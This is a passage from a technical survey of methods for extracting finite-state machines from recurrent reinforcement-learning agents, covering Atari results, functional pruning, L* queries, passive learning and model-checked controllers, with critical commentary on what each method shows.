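Koul and colleagues extracted machines from agents that they had trained with A3C on six deterministic Atari games. For each game they built four machines, using two sizes of bottleneck for the memory and two for the observations. These are the results for the smallest pair (64 memory units and 100 observation units):

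| Game | Original agent's score | Machine's score | States before and after minimising | Observation symbols before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 380, 4 | 374, 12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 49, 33 | 1, 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173, 13 | 1,167, 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898, 8 | 1,874, 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,335 | 1,495, 8 | 1,502, 29 |

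The other three Pong machines each ended with three states, one for each action in the researchers' version of the game. In these machines, each observation symbol leads to the same state, whatever the previous state was. Koul and colleagues conclude that the Pong agent reacts to the current frame and, like the network they had trained on the Amnesia task, needs no memory.

Bowling and Freeway are interpreted in the opposite way, since a machine with only one observation symbol must be open-loop, meaning that it chooses actions without responding to the screen. The Bowling machine plays an opening sequence and then repeats a loop of actions, which is hard to notice by watching the game. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the agent moves up at every step. This earns 21 points, compared with about 30 for a DQN agent.

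In Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing, the transitions depend on both the state and the observation, so Koul and colleagues conclude that these agents use both memory and the screen. They did not try to work out what the states mean. The Breakout and Space Invaders machines play considerably worse than the original agents, because the bottlenecks reproduce some rare situations badly. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first wall, but the machine never does, so the game times out.

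The evidence that the Bowling and Freeway agents ignore the screen is stronger than the evidence that the Pong agent ignores its memory. The Bowling and Freeway machines had only one observation symbol even before minimisation, because the observation bottleneck gave every frame the same code. Each network therefore played whole games with a constant in place of the picture, and it kept its full score without fine-tuning. This directly tested whether the network needed the screen. The Pong machine started with more than 370 observation symbols and looked memoryless only after minimisation had merged its states.

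### How minimisation can turn a routine into a rule

Suppose an agent repeats three steps for as long as the game lasts, and the screen looks different at each step:

| State | Action | Recorded observation | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | up | o1 | B |
| B | up | o2 | C |
| C | down | o3 | A |

Every state in this machine has only one recorded next state, so the machine never branches. States A and B have the same action, and no recorded observation occurred in both, so they are compatible and minimisation can merge them into a single state, Up. State C becomes Down.

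In the smaller machine, o1 keeps the agent in Up and o2 moves it to Down. Someone reading the diagram would conclude that the agent watches the screen and turns around when o2 appears. Merging o1 and o3 into one symbol, which is possible because both lead to Up wherever the record has an entry for them, strengthens this impression. Filling the last blank cell with Down then gives a complete memoryless rule in which the agent goes up on o1 or o3 and down on o2.

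A network that ignores the screen and counts to three would fit the record equally well. In the earlier example with six states, the memoryless and open-loop machines were the same size. Here the open-loop counter needs three states and the memoryless rule needs two, so a procedure that minimizes machine size always returns the memoryless rule.

The same thing happens with longer records. Suppose each observation symbol $o$ is always followed by the same action, $\lambda(o)$. Let $s_a$ be a state that outputs action $a$. Then the transition function

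$$\hat\delta(s, o) = s_{\lambda(o)} \quad \text{for every state } s$$

reproduces the whole record with one state per action. No Moore machine can do it with fewer, because each state has only one action. The minimal machine therefore has as many states as the agent has actions in use, and this is true whether the network tracks the ball, counts steps or does something else.

Pong comes close to meeting this condition. One of Koul and colleagues' Pong machines had 373 states and 372 observation symbols before minimisation, so almost every moment of the repeated rally could have its own symbol. Three states for three actions is what the procedure should produce from such a record, so this result says little about how the agent works. (The fourth machine, with four states, may reflect a symbol that preceded different actions at different times, or the minimisation may have missed a smaller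 solution.)

The Bowling result differed because its record contained only one symbol. A machine with one symbol can only follow a fixed path, so it needs enough states to track its position in the routine, and 24 to 33 states remained. The contrast between a "memoryless" Pong agent and an "open-loop" Bowling agent may therefore reflect the number of observation codes as much as the agents. When Danesh and colleagues extracted two machines from one of their own Bowling agents, the observation bottlenecks did distinguish between frames, and the minimal machines kept 12 and 10 symbols.

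### Starting from the large machine

Danesh and colleagues found minimal machines very hard to interpret. They compare such a machine to the shortest program for a problem, which is rarely the easiest to understand. In their minimal machine for MsPacman, a single state had outgoing arrows for frames with nothing in common that a person could see. Some frames came from the start of the game, with most of the dots uneaten, others from the middle, with and without a ghost close by, and others from near the end.

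They therefore leave the large machine as it is and simplify only the drawing:

- A series of states with one way forward becomes a single dotted arrow, labelled with its length.
- A loop that the machine goes through only once per visit is unrolled into a straight line, which can then be shortened in the same way.
- Several observations that lead from one state to the same next state become one arrow, labelled with the number of observations.
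- The periods at the start and end of an episode, when the agent's actions have no effect, become one arrow each. A person has to mark where these periods begin and end.

The machine behaves exactly as before, but the drawing now shows mainly the decision points, the states where different observations lead to different next states. The Bowling machine had 630 states and 552 observation symbols, but only five decision points. In the three-step example above, the diagram would shrink to one loop labelled "3", and readers would have no reason to think the agent was waiting for o2.

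### What differs between two frames

Danesh and colleagues developed differential attention, a variant of integrated gradients, to find which difference between two frames sends the machine down one branch rather than the other at a decision point. It compares two frames that the agent saw at that decision point, using one as the baseline for the other, whereas ordinary integrated gradients compare the current image with an artificial baseline such as a black screen.

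Completeness still holds, so for any one unit of the observation encoder, the pixel scores sum to the difference between the unit's outputs for the two frames before rounding. If the unit outputs 0.6 for one frame and 0.4 for the other, the scores sum to 0.2, even though the outputs round to 1 and 0. Danesh and colleagues compute such a map for each unit whose rounded value differs between the two frames, then average the absolute values of the scores across units to get one heat map.

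Using a real frame as the baseline removes an arbitrary choice and makes clear what the map should explain. But the method still interpolates linearly between the two images, so the intermediate images are blends. If the ball's position differs between the two images, a blend contains two faint balls, which the agent never sees in play. Averaging over all the units that differ is another weakness, because the choice of branch may depend on only one. A researcher could check this by changing one unit of the code at a time and seeing which change sends the network to the other branch.

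### Cutting branches

A difference between frames can select a branch without making the agent play any better. The frames at many Atari decision points looked almost identical, and the play that followed the different branches was often very similar. Danesh and colleagues suspected that much of the branching was an accident of training, so they tested it with a procedure they call functional pruning:

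1. Run the machine several times and count how often it takes each branch.
2. At a decision point, remove the least used branch. Whenever the machine would have taken it, send the machine down the most used branch instead.
3. Play the game again. If the score does not fall by more than a set tolerance, make the cut permanent. Otherwise restore the branch.
4. Continue with the next branch, from the least used to the most used.

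Minimisation is meant to reduce the number of states while keeping the recorded behaviour. Functional pruning only has to keep the score, and it can change the behaviour because the two branches at a decision point may contain different actions. Pruning is tested by playing the game, whereas minimisation is computed from the transition table. If pruning removes every decision point, Danesh and colleagues call the resulting machine a "pruned open-loop" policy.

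### The odd and even rounds of Pong

The Pong agent reached the maximum score of 21 by winning each point with a similar, though not always identical, kill shot. In the simplified drawing, the extracted machine had one decision point, state 197, which it entered once per round. Three loops started there, each containing the play for one point.

Danesh and colleagues applied differential attention to the choice between two of the loops. The sample frames looked almost the same to a person. The map was brightest around the ball and the tips of the paddles, and on close inspection, the ball's position and appearance differed slightly between the frames. They traced the difference to the game, which starts the ball in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds.

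A viewer who saw only the map could reasonably have concluded that the agent was judging the ball's position to plan its shot. Pruning contradicts this. Danesh and colleagues removed every branch except one, so that the machine played the same loop in every round, and it still won 21 points. The agent responded to the difference between odd and even rounds, but one routine was good enough for both. (The difference between odd and even rounds explains a choice between two loops. Danesh and colleagues do not explain what selects the third.)

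This result fits Greydanus and colleagues' suspicion, based on saliency maps of another Pong agent, that the kill shot was a precise series of actions. It is better evidence than the maps because it comes from making the machine play a fixed series of actions and checking the score.

### Seven games without decision points

Danesh and colleagues studied seven deterministic games: five of the six in Koul and colleagues' study (all but Freeway), plus MsPacman and Seaquest. In every game, pruning removed all the decision points without lowering the score, and in MsPacman it raised the score by 20 points. Before pruning, the MsPacman machine had 34 decision points, or 19 excluding the start and end periods, and it took most of its branches only once in a game.

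They then repeated the analysis with agents trained by R2D2, a later algorithm designed for recurrent networks. These are the results for the smaller of two pairs of bottlenecks. The last column applies to minimal machines, in which every single state turned out to be a decision point:

| Game | States | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | Decision points after minimising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
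| Bowling | 781 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Boxing | 1,320 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Breakout | 3,391 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| MsPacman | 1,201 | 21 | 0 | 27 |
| Pong | 291 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Seaquest | 2,819 | 28 | 0 | 23 |
| Space Invaders | 1,802 | 63 | 0 | 28 |

The Pong row is the three-step example on a larger scale. A machine with 291 states that never branched became a machine with three states that all branched. One of the two Pong machines from the A3C agents changed in the same way, from no decision points to three. (The paper's text names Boxing as the only game with an A3C machine that was open-loop before pruning, but its table also lists this Pong machine.)

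Two teams reached different conclusions about the Boxing agent. Koul and colleagues concluded from their minimal machines that it used both memory and observations, while Danesh and colleagues found no decision points in their machine, even before pruning. Both teams used the same kind of network and training for the A3C agents, so the disagreement most likely comes from how they analysed the machines, though separately trained agents can also differ.

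### Tasks where pruning stops

Danesh and colleagues also tested pruning on standard control tasks with random starting positions. Some branches survived there, so pruning does not always remove every branch. If it did, the Atari result would mean little.

In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. Pruning reduced one machine from six decision points to two, one that pushes left and one that pushes right. While pushing left, the machine switches to the right once the pole's velocity becomes positive, so it pushes the cart in the direction the pole is falling. While pushing right, it uses both the velocity and the angle of the pole to decide when to switch back. Because the two rules differ, the machine uses memory: its choice also depends on which way it was already pushing.

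In Acrobot, the pendulum task, the agent applies a torque at the middle joint. The pruned machine alternates between two states with opposite torques. It pushes the lower part up until that part can rise no further, then reverses the torque to add to the pull of gravity on the way down. Repeating this builds momentum. Pruning slightly reduced the agent's performance, but within the tolerance. Differential attention picked out the angle of the first joint and the velocity of the second.

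These tasks are a useful positive control because pruning kept the branches that the physics requires, and the result made sense to people who knew the task. In Lunar Lander, around 200 decision points remained. But the control tasks differ from the Atari games in more than their random starts. Their observations are a few physical measurements instead of images, and their networks and bottlenecks are much smaller, so the comparison does not establish that determinism alone made the Atari branches unnecessary.

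### Responding to an input and needing it

Danesh and colleagues compare a pruned open-loop policy to a driver who knows two equally good routes to a store and chooses between them by whether the temperature is odd or even. The temperature determines the route, but the driver would arrive just as quickly by always taking the same one.

An agent with memory $h$ responds to the difference between frames $o$ and $o'$ if

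$$\pi(h, o) \neq \pi(h, o')$$

where $\pi$ is the action it takes after seeing the frame. The agent's success depends on that response only if removing it lowers the average score $J$:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{cut}}) > 0$$

A saliency map measures the response, and functional pruning measures the loss. In Pong, the response was real and the loss was zero.

If two branches lead to the same expected return, both have an advantage of zero, so reinforcement learning does not favour either one. The network can therefore keep a harmless response, choosing between the branches using whatever feature it happened to learn.

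A faithful saliency map can also mislead by highlighting features that don't matter to the agent's performance. At one MsPacman decision point, differential attention was strongest at a spot in the middle of the maze that showed whether Pac-Man was there, and weaker at a spot that showed a ghost. Danesh and colleagues could remove the branch without hurting performance, and they interpret the features as arbitrary landmarks. Someone who saw only the map could naturally conclude that the agent was avoiding the ghost.

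If the features do serve as landmarks, however, the original network may need them to keep its place in a routine. The pruned machine keeps its place through its own state, which shows that the task can be done without the observation. It doesn't show whether the network that Danesh and colleagues trained could do the same.

Pruning tests what the task requires. To test what the network relies on, a researcher would have to replace the frames it receives, for example by giving it the even-round picture in every round, and let it continue to play. Koul and colleagues' Bowling network passed a severe version of this test when its observation bottleneck turned every frame into the same code. No comparable result exists for the Pong network.

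An agent's outputs can also respond to old observations that it doesn't need to score well. In *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025) used derivatives to measure how strongly an agent's outputs respond to earlier observations. They then rebuilt the agent's memory at each step from only the last $m$ observations and checked its score. In CartPole, where the current observation contains everything the agent needs, an LSTM agent responded to observations that were on average 9.6 steps old, but it scored best when it had only the current observation ($m = 1$).

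The figure of 9.6 overstates how far back the agent looks, because the formula measures an observation's age from the end of the recorded window, even when that observation affected a much earlier action. An agent that only ever used the preceding observation would average about 9 in a window of 40 steps. The contrast with the score still holds whatever the exact figure, because any response to old observations was unnecessary at $m = 1$. Two of the four kinds of network, however, needed more than one observation to reach their best score, so the number needed varies between agents trained on the same task.

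The corrupted frames in Wang, He and colleagues' experiments showed that an unneeded response can also do harm. In their fully visible games, all seven types of memory also lowered the average score compared with an agent without memory. The branch for odd and even rounds does a Pong agent no harm as long as the game always starts the ball in one of two places. A pruned machine doesn't show what the original network would do if the ball started in a third place.

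### Does determinism make the result trivial?

One objection is that deterministic games make this outcome likely. Replaying an agent's actions from one episode gives the same score, so an equally good open-loop policy exists even for an agent that follows the ball perfectly. *First return, then explore* (2020), a study of exploration in Atari games, points out that an agent can also score highly by memorising which action goes with each state, which corresponds to the memoryless explanation of Pong.

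Danesh and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that a recurrent network will not necessarily learn an open-loop solution just because one exists. They add that most of their networks did not learn one, since the machines extracted from them had decision points. One could reasonably have expected the networks to use the screen to develop a more general policy, so it was surprising that they used it for choices that made no difference.

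Other evidence supports part of this reply by showing that learning methods differ in how much they exploit determinism. Machado and colleagues reproduce Hausknecht and Stone's comparison of networks evolved to play 61 Atari games. Networks evolved without any randomness did better in the ordinary games than those evolved with some, but much worse once the games became slightly random. *Dopamine (2018)*, a software framework for reinforcement learning, uses sticky actions by default, and in its tests they typically lowered the scores of two standard agents. That could mean that agents lose the benefit of memorising, or only that the games become harder.

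The reply does not fully answer the objection, because the number of decision points also depends on how finely the bottleneck divides the agent's memory. In a deterministic game, every run of the machine is the same, so a decision point can appear only if the machine returns to a state during the game and leaves it by a different route. Only two of the 3,391 states in the table's Breakout machine branched. If almost every moment has its own code, the machine is a long chain and will look open-loop even if the network was following the ball at every step.

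A coarser code would produce a different kind of machine. The three-state paddle controller from the beginning (Wait, Rise and Fall) constantly returns to each state, and the ball's position determines which state comes next. If each state always led to the same next state, the paddle would get stuck or move without regard to the ball, so pruning would have to keep the branches. If every frame had its own code, the same controller would become a chain with no branches to prune.

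Pong is the most convincing of the seven cases because its machine returned to the same state in every round. When pruning forced it to take the same transition out of that state each time, it won every point. This shows that one fixed series of actions repeatedly beats the game's built-in opponent. The Boxing machine never branched, so pruning could not test it.

An agent known to react to the screen would be a good control. One could train it with sticky actions, confirm that it copes with them, and then extract a machine while it plays the deterministic version of the game. If that machine could also be pruned to an open-loop policy, the seven results would mainly reflect the games and the fineness of the code. Danesh and colleagues do not report such a test. They tried their method on randomised Atari games, but those machines were too large and disconnected to analyse easily.

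A simpler experiment would test the original Pong agent and its pruned machine with sticky actions. The pruned machine cannot detect that an action has been repeated, so its paddle movements should soon stop matching the ball's position. If the original agent recovered more often, its responses to the screen would be useful in a way that the deterministic game never required.

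## What other ways are there to extract a machine, and what can be proved about it?

The number of decision points Danesh and colleagues found depended partly on how finely a bottleneck divided the agent's memory. Other methods obtain a machine's states by dividing the memory space directly, by querying the network with chosen inputs, or by comparing recorded episodes. If the extracted machine acts in an environment whose rules are fully known, software can also prove properties of it that no number of test runs could establish.

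### Regions of memory

In the 1990s, Giles, Omlin and other researchers extracted machines from networks trained to accept or reject strings of symbols. Most of their methods assumed that a well-trained network's hidden states form clusters, each matching one state of the smallest correct machine, as Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) explain in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*.

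Omlin and Giles's method cuts the range of each memory unit into $q$ equal intervals, which divides the memory space into boxes. Starting from the initial memory, it feeds in every symbol, records which box each one leads to, and repeats this from each new box until no more appear. Each box reached becomes a state. A single memory vector represents each box, so the recorded transitions may be wrong for other vectors in the same box.

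Dividing each of $d$ memory units into $q$ intervals gives $q^d$ boxes. With two intervals per unit, 8 units give 256 boxes, but the 32 units of Koul and colleagues' Atari agents give more than four billion. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) points out that the original demonstration used only eight units. Clustering algorithms such as k-means avoid the grid by grouping the memory vectors the network actually produces, but someone has to choose the number of clusters.

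Both approaches fix the regions before extraction begins. If one region contains two memories that lead to different behaviour, the method cannot detect this. Researchers therefore usually repeat the extraction with several settings and use a rule of thumb to pick the best machine.

### Asking the network

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) defines states by behaviour instead of location. Two histories belong to the same state if every continuation has the same outcome after both. L* learns a machine by sending two kinds of query to a "teacher". A membership query checks whether the teacher accepts a particular string. An equivalence query proposes a machine and requests a counterexample, a string on which the machine and the teacher disagree. Weiss and colleagues use the trained network as the teacher.

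*Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates L* with strings that contain an even number of a's and an even number of b's. This is the fifth Tomita grammar, for which Koul and colleagues' smaller bottleneck gave 115 states instead of four. L* keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each continuation. Each cell records whether the teacher accepts the history followed by the continuation.

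The table starts with one column, in which nothing follows the history. The teacher accepts the empty string and rejects "a" and "b", so the machine needs at least two states. The teacher also accepts "aa" and rejects "ab", which completes a first guess with two states. That machine rejects "bb", but the teacher accepts it.

L* adds this counterexample and its beginning, "b", to the rows. The histories "a" and "b" look the same so far, since the teacher rejects both. But another "a" turns them into "aa", which the teacher accepts, and "ba", which it rejects. L* therefore adds "a" as a second column. The next guess has three states and wrongly accepts "abb", which leads to a third column and four distinct rows:

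| History | Nothing added | "a" added | "b" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | reject | reject |
| a | reject | accept | reject |
| b | reject | reject | accept |
| ab | reject | reject | reject |

Every longer history has the same row as one of these four. For example, "aba" has the same row as "b", so reading an "a" in the state for "ab" leads to the state for "b".

### Looking for counterexamples

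Running the network on a string answers a membership query but not an equivalence query. To handle equivalence queries, Weiss and colleagues build a second machine from regions of the network's memory space, starting with one region that covers everything, and explore it alongside the L* machine. When the two machines classify a string differently, the method runs the network on that string to find out which machine is wrong. If the L* machine is wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the region machine is wrong, the method splits one region in two and restarts the comparison, so the regions become finer only where the network's behaviour requires it.

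Every counterexample found this way is a real disagreement with the network, so every state in the L* machine reflects a difference in how the network treats some strings. Weiss and colleagues say that agreement between the two machines still does not guarantee that either matches the network. For some networks the search took a long time and produced machines with more than 30,000 states, so they set limits and kept the last L* machine. The counterexamples also showed that some networks with perfect scores on their training and test strings had not learned the intended rule.

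Theoretical results suggest that the equivalence query is the main obstacle. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) notes that finding the smallest machine for a fixed set of examples is NP-hard, whereas L* needs only polynomial time if a teacher answers both membership and equivalence queries. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a recurrent language model with ReLU units is equivalent to a given probabilistic automaton. Their proof assumes unlimited precision. Rounding limits a real network to finitely many memory states, but 32 numbers of 32 bits each still allow $2^{1024}$ of them.

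For a game-playing agent, a membership query would mean feeding the network a chosen sequence of observations and reading off the action. This could distinguish a memoryless agent from an open-loop one when the recorded games can't. But L* needs a finite set of symbols, so someone must first convert the frames into symbols. Many of the sequences L* tries would also be impossible in the game. The network still outputs actions for them, so the extracted machine may gain states that matter only for those sequences.

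### Merging recorded histories

Passive learning builds a machine from recorded behaviour alone. Hudák and colleagues apply one such algorithm, Alergia, to recurrent agents. Alergia arranges the recorded episodes in a tree, where episodes share a branch until their observations or actions differ. It then merges two nodes if the agent's behaviour after each looks statistically similar.

Suppose an agent moved up 60 of 100 times after one history and 30 of 100 times after another. The $\chi^2$ test that Hudák and colleagues use gives a statistic of 18.2, above the usual cut-off of 3.84, so the two histories remain separate states. If the counts were 12 of 20 and 6 of 20, the proportions would be the same, but the statistic would be 3.6 and the histories could merge. Rare situations therefore tend to merge for lack of evidence, much as blank cells allow states to merge in Koul and colleagues'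 tables. With unlimited data, Alergia would recover the finite controller underlying the network's behaviour, if there is one.

Ordinary passive learning also needs a finite set of symbols. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) instead labels transitions with ranges of numbers, so one transition can cover, for example, any input between 0 and 10. The user divides the inputs into classes beforehand, and the method can detect some divisions that are too coarse. On the Tomita grammars and versions of them with decimal inputs, the extracted machines had one to four states and matched the networks on every test string.

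That result is less conclusive than it sounds. The network for the sixth grammar misclassified 0.11% of strings, yet the machine extracted from it had three states, as the correct machine does. If the extracted machine is the correct one, the fidelity test missed the strings on which the network errs. Slimi and colleagues also warn that widening the ranges can make a machine accept strings that the network rejects. They tested classifiers, not reinforcement learning agents.

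### Computing a controller's exact value

A model checker is a program that determines whether a mathematical model of a system has a stated property. To check a finite-state controller, it combines the controller with a POMDP whose transition probabilities are known. Each combined state is a pair $(s,n)$ of an environment state and a memory node. If $s$ produces observation $z$, the probability of the next pair is

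$$\Pr(s',n' \mid s,n) = \eta(n' \mid n,z)\sum_a \alpha(a \mid n,z)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$$

where $\alpha$ is the controller's rule for choosing actions, $\eta$ its rule for changing nodes, and $P$ the environment's rule for changing states. No choices remain open, so the controller's value follows from a system of linear equations, one for each pair.

For example, suppose a robot under a one-node controller has a 50% chance per step of reaching its target, a 10% chance of crashing and a 40% chance of staying where it is. Its probability $v$ of eventually reaching the target satisfies $v = 0.5 + 0.4v$, so $v = 5/6$. Simulating 512 episodes would only estimate this probability, with a typical error of about 0.016.

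In a deterministic Atari game, running an extracted machine once gives its exact score. Model checking becomes useful when chance affects the outcome, but it requires a list of the environment's states and their transition probabilities. That list would be too long to build for a game whose state fills 128 bytes.

### Repairing a controller that fails

In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu use the model checker to guide extraction. They extract a controller with a small quantised bottleneck and check it against a requirement, such as reaching a target with a given probability while avoiding obstacles. If the controller fails, the model checker identifies critical pairs of memory node and environment state.

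The method then measures the entropy of the controller's action probabilities at these pairs. High entropy means that the choice is close to random, so the network probably lacks training there, and the method retrains it with data from the critical states. Low entropy suggests that the controller has too little memory, and the method adds a unit to the bottleneck. (The paper's overview gives this rule the other way round, but its worked example follows the version given here.)

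In that example, an agent can't tell three starting states apart and must reach a goal with probability of at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always goes up succeeds a third of the time. Its choices have zero entropy, so it gets more memory, and a two-node controller that alternates between up and down meets the requirement.

The extracted controllers had between 2 and 16 nodes. In the largest problem, with 160,000 states, a nine-node controller had a 98% chance of reaching its target safely. Carr and colleagues describe their results as within 2% of the optimum, but their table shows costs about 10% higher than an established solver's in one maze and 9% higher in one grid. The solvers ran out of memory on the largest problems, so there is no optimum to compare with. The table also omits the neural network's value, so it doesn't show how much performance was lost in extraction.

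### LEXPOP

Hudák and colleagues do report the network's value. Their system, LEXPOP, trains a recurrent policy by reinforcement learning, whereas Carr and colleagues trained their network to imitate a policy that could see the full state. LEXPOP then records about a million steps, extracts a controller and computes the controller's exact value with the model checker Storm.

LEXPOP extracts controllers either with Alergia or with a new network called SIG (self-interpretable Gumbel softmax network), which learns to imitate the original. SIG's memory has one entry for each node, so ten entries allow ten nodes, whereas ten three-valued units would allow 59,049. To choose the next node at random, SIG adds random noise $g$ to the nodes' scores $p$. Picking the highest total would block the training signal, so during training the memory is a blend:

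$$y = \text{softmax}\big((p+g)/\tau\big)$$

As training lowers the temperature $\tau$, the blend approaches a choice of one node.

The table shows results averaged over ten runs, leaving out the extreme ones. Higher values are better in every row, and the values in the last three rows are probabilities of reaching the target. SAYNT is a planning program that searches for a controller directly in the model.

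| Problem | States | Neural policy | Alergia (nodes) | SIG (up to 3 nodes) | SAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 | 8.59 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 | −36.91 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 | −10.45 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 | −16.12 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 | 0.80 |
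| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Extraction usually reduced performance slightly. In maze-10, the reduction turned a lead over SAYNT into a slight deficit. In rocks-16, the neural policy was already far behind SAYNT, so extraction was not the main cause of the gap. The comparison with the neural policy is approximate because that policy's values come from simulation. Hudák and colleagues also removed illegal actions from the policy before recording it, so the controllers imitate a slightly different policy from the one in the table.

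The losses were larger when one controller had to handle many versions of a problem and was scored by its value in the worst one. In avoid-large, which has 7,056 versions, the gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. The same imitating network matched the original when it had continuous memory, so the limited memory caused the gap. More nodes did not always help. In a problem with moving obstacles, Alergia's controllers averaged about ten nodes and a worst-case value of −159, while SIG's averaged about five nodes and −87.

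Hudák and colleagues could not get Carr and colleagues' program to run, so nobody has compared the two systems on the same problems. Both groups show that a controller with few nodes can perform well, but not that the network uses its memory in the same way. The three-node limit in the table was set in advance. Hudák and colleagues also made SIG larger than the original network so that it could do more without memory, and trained it in a way that discourages using memory. These two choices make verification easier, but they bias the controller as an explanation of what the original agent remembers.

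### What the proof covers

The model checker's result applies to the extracted controller in the given model. It applies to the original network only if someone shows that the network and the controller are equivalent, and equal performance isn't enough to show that. Suppose a network steers left around an obstacle and its extracted controller steers right, and both reach the target 98% of the time. The model checker can prove that the controller never enters the left-hand corridor, but the network enters it in every episode.

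A weaker guarantee is possible when the network and controller aren't fully equivalent. If, given the same history, they choose different actions with an average probability of $\epsilon$ per step, then the probability that their behaviour diverges within $T$ steps is at most $T\epsilon$. Their probabilities of reaching a target within that time also differ by at most $T\epsilon$. Using this bound to guarantee a difference below 0.01 over 600 steps requires fewer than one disagreement per 60,000 steps on average. Measuring such a low rate by sampling gives statistical confidence rather than a proof.

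*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* is about verifying the recurrent policy itself. It reports that an earlier direct method assumes deterministic transitions and complete knowledge of the environment, and becomes intractable over long episodes.

### A proof for the machine and a condition for the network

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) explicitly go from machine to network. They train small recurrent controllers to do arithmetic by reading and writing symbols on a grid. The controllers learn by imitating the steps of a known algorithm, not from rewards. Some trained on additions of at most three digits and then added 5,000-digit numbers correctly.

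Such tests can't establish that a controller is correct for inputs of every length. Papazov and colleagues built a 14-state controller that does every binary addition of up to three digits correctly but stops too early on longer ones. They also proved that no algorithm can calculate, for every pair of such controllers, how long the test inputs must be to guarantee that two controllers that agree on the tests agree on all inputs.

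They therefore extract a machine in one of two ways. The first, metric extraction, clusters hidden states. It links those that lie within a small distance of each other, treats each connected group as a state, and merges groups until each combination of state and symbol leads to only one next state. If this produces a contradiction, it halves the distance and starts again. The second, annealing, works for a controller whose memory is a set of probabilities over states. Further training with the penalty $1 - \|p\|^2$ pushes each set of transition probabilities $p$ towards a single choice. The penalty is 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5) and 0 for (1, 0). The machine then uses the most probable option.

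Papazov and colleagues proved that eight extracted machines each carry out the intended algorithm on inputs of any length. The AI model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs. Each proof matches a machine's states to phases of the known algorithm and shows that every step preserves the match.

Extending the result to the network takes an additional condition. For annealed controllers, let $\varepsilon$ be the furthest that the network's memory ever strays from the machine's state, $\rho$ the largest rounding error in a score, and $\mu$ the smallest lead of the correct action's score over any other. The network always acts like the machine if

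$$\mu > \varepsilon + 2\rho$$

With a lead of 0.9 and rounding errors of 0.01, the memory could deviate by any amount less than 0.88. However, the limit on $\varepsilon$ must hold for every valid input at every step. Metric extraction similarly assumes that no further run would change the extracted diagram. In one experiment the diagram stopped changing after 23 runs, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. The guarantee for the machine is therefore unconditional, but the guarantee for the network depends on this assumption.

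### Using the machine instead of the network

The problem disappears if the controller replaces the network, which is what LEXPOP is for. The guarantee then covers the policy that chooses the actions, as long as the model describes the environment correctly. But the controller is then the policy rather than an explanation of one. Its safety doesn't depend on whether it resembles the original network, and its proven value doesn't explain why that network acted as it did. Even as a policy, a controller with few nodes may be hard to read if it has thousands of possible observations.

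Pan and colleagues only partly replace the network with a machine. They group a robot's camera images into symbols and run a version of L* that looks up answers in recorded demonstrations instead of querying a teacher. The resulting machine divides a task into phases, such as grasping and aligning, and supplies an average action for each transition. In a real Lego-stacking task, their policy succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 59% for a much larger neural policy.

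The machine provides only a rough action, however, and a second network adds a correction at every step:

$$\hat a_t = a_t^{\text{base}} + \text{correction}(q_t, o_t, a_t^{\text{base}})$$

where $q_t$ is the machine's state and $o_t$ the observation. The diagram really is part of the policy, so a person can see which phase the robot is in. But a proof about the diagram alone would not cover the robot's movements unless it also limited how large the correction can be.

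## When is an extracted machine wrong or unreadable?

An extracted machine can behave differently from its network in situations missing from the recorded games, and even an accurate machine can be too large to read. More fundamentally, a finite-state machine has separate states, and a network's memory may not be organised that way.

### Situations missing from the recordings

Koul and colleagues' Breakout network scored 773, but the four machines they extracted from it scored between 377 and 423. In Space Invaders, the score fell from 1,820 to between 1,040 and 1,430. Each machine scored the same before and after minimisation, so the loss came from rounding the memory and observations to three values. The Breakout agent scored at most 85 right after the researchers inserted the bottlenecks that do this rounding, and fine-tuning recovered much but not all of the loss.

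Koul and colleagues attribute the extracted machine's failures to rare situations, such as having to press fire after clearing the first wall in Breakout. But clearing that wall earns 432 points, so a game that ends at 423 points ends before this situation arises. Unless the published scores are averages over games of different lengths, something else must also have gone wrong.

Bigger bottlenecks did not help, since the two machines with 128 memory units had the lowest Breakout scores. But extraction doesn't always lower the score. Danesh and colleagues' two Space Invaders machines both scored 1,820, the same as Koul and colleagues' original network.

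In Lunar Lander, the loss came from minimisation instead. Danesh and colleagues' two machines scored 180.4 and 204.9 before minimisation, and 165 and 147 after it. They do not give the network's own score. The likely cause, as with the Lunar Lander machine whose score fell from 198 to 115, is that minimisation fills blank cells arbitrarily. Functional pruning, which tests every cut by running the machine, lowered the score by only about eight points in each case.

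Koul and colleagues suggest training the bottlenecks to capture rare but critical states. These states are hard to identify. One could look for moments when the rounded network's action probabilities differ most from the original's, and add more of those moments to the training data.

### Equal scores, different actions

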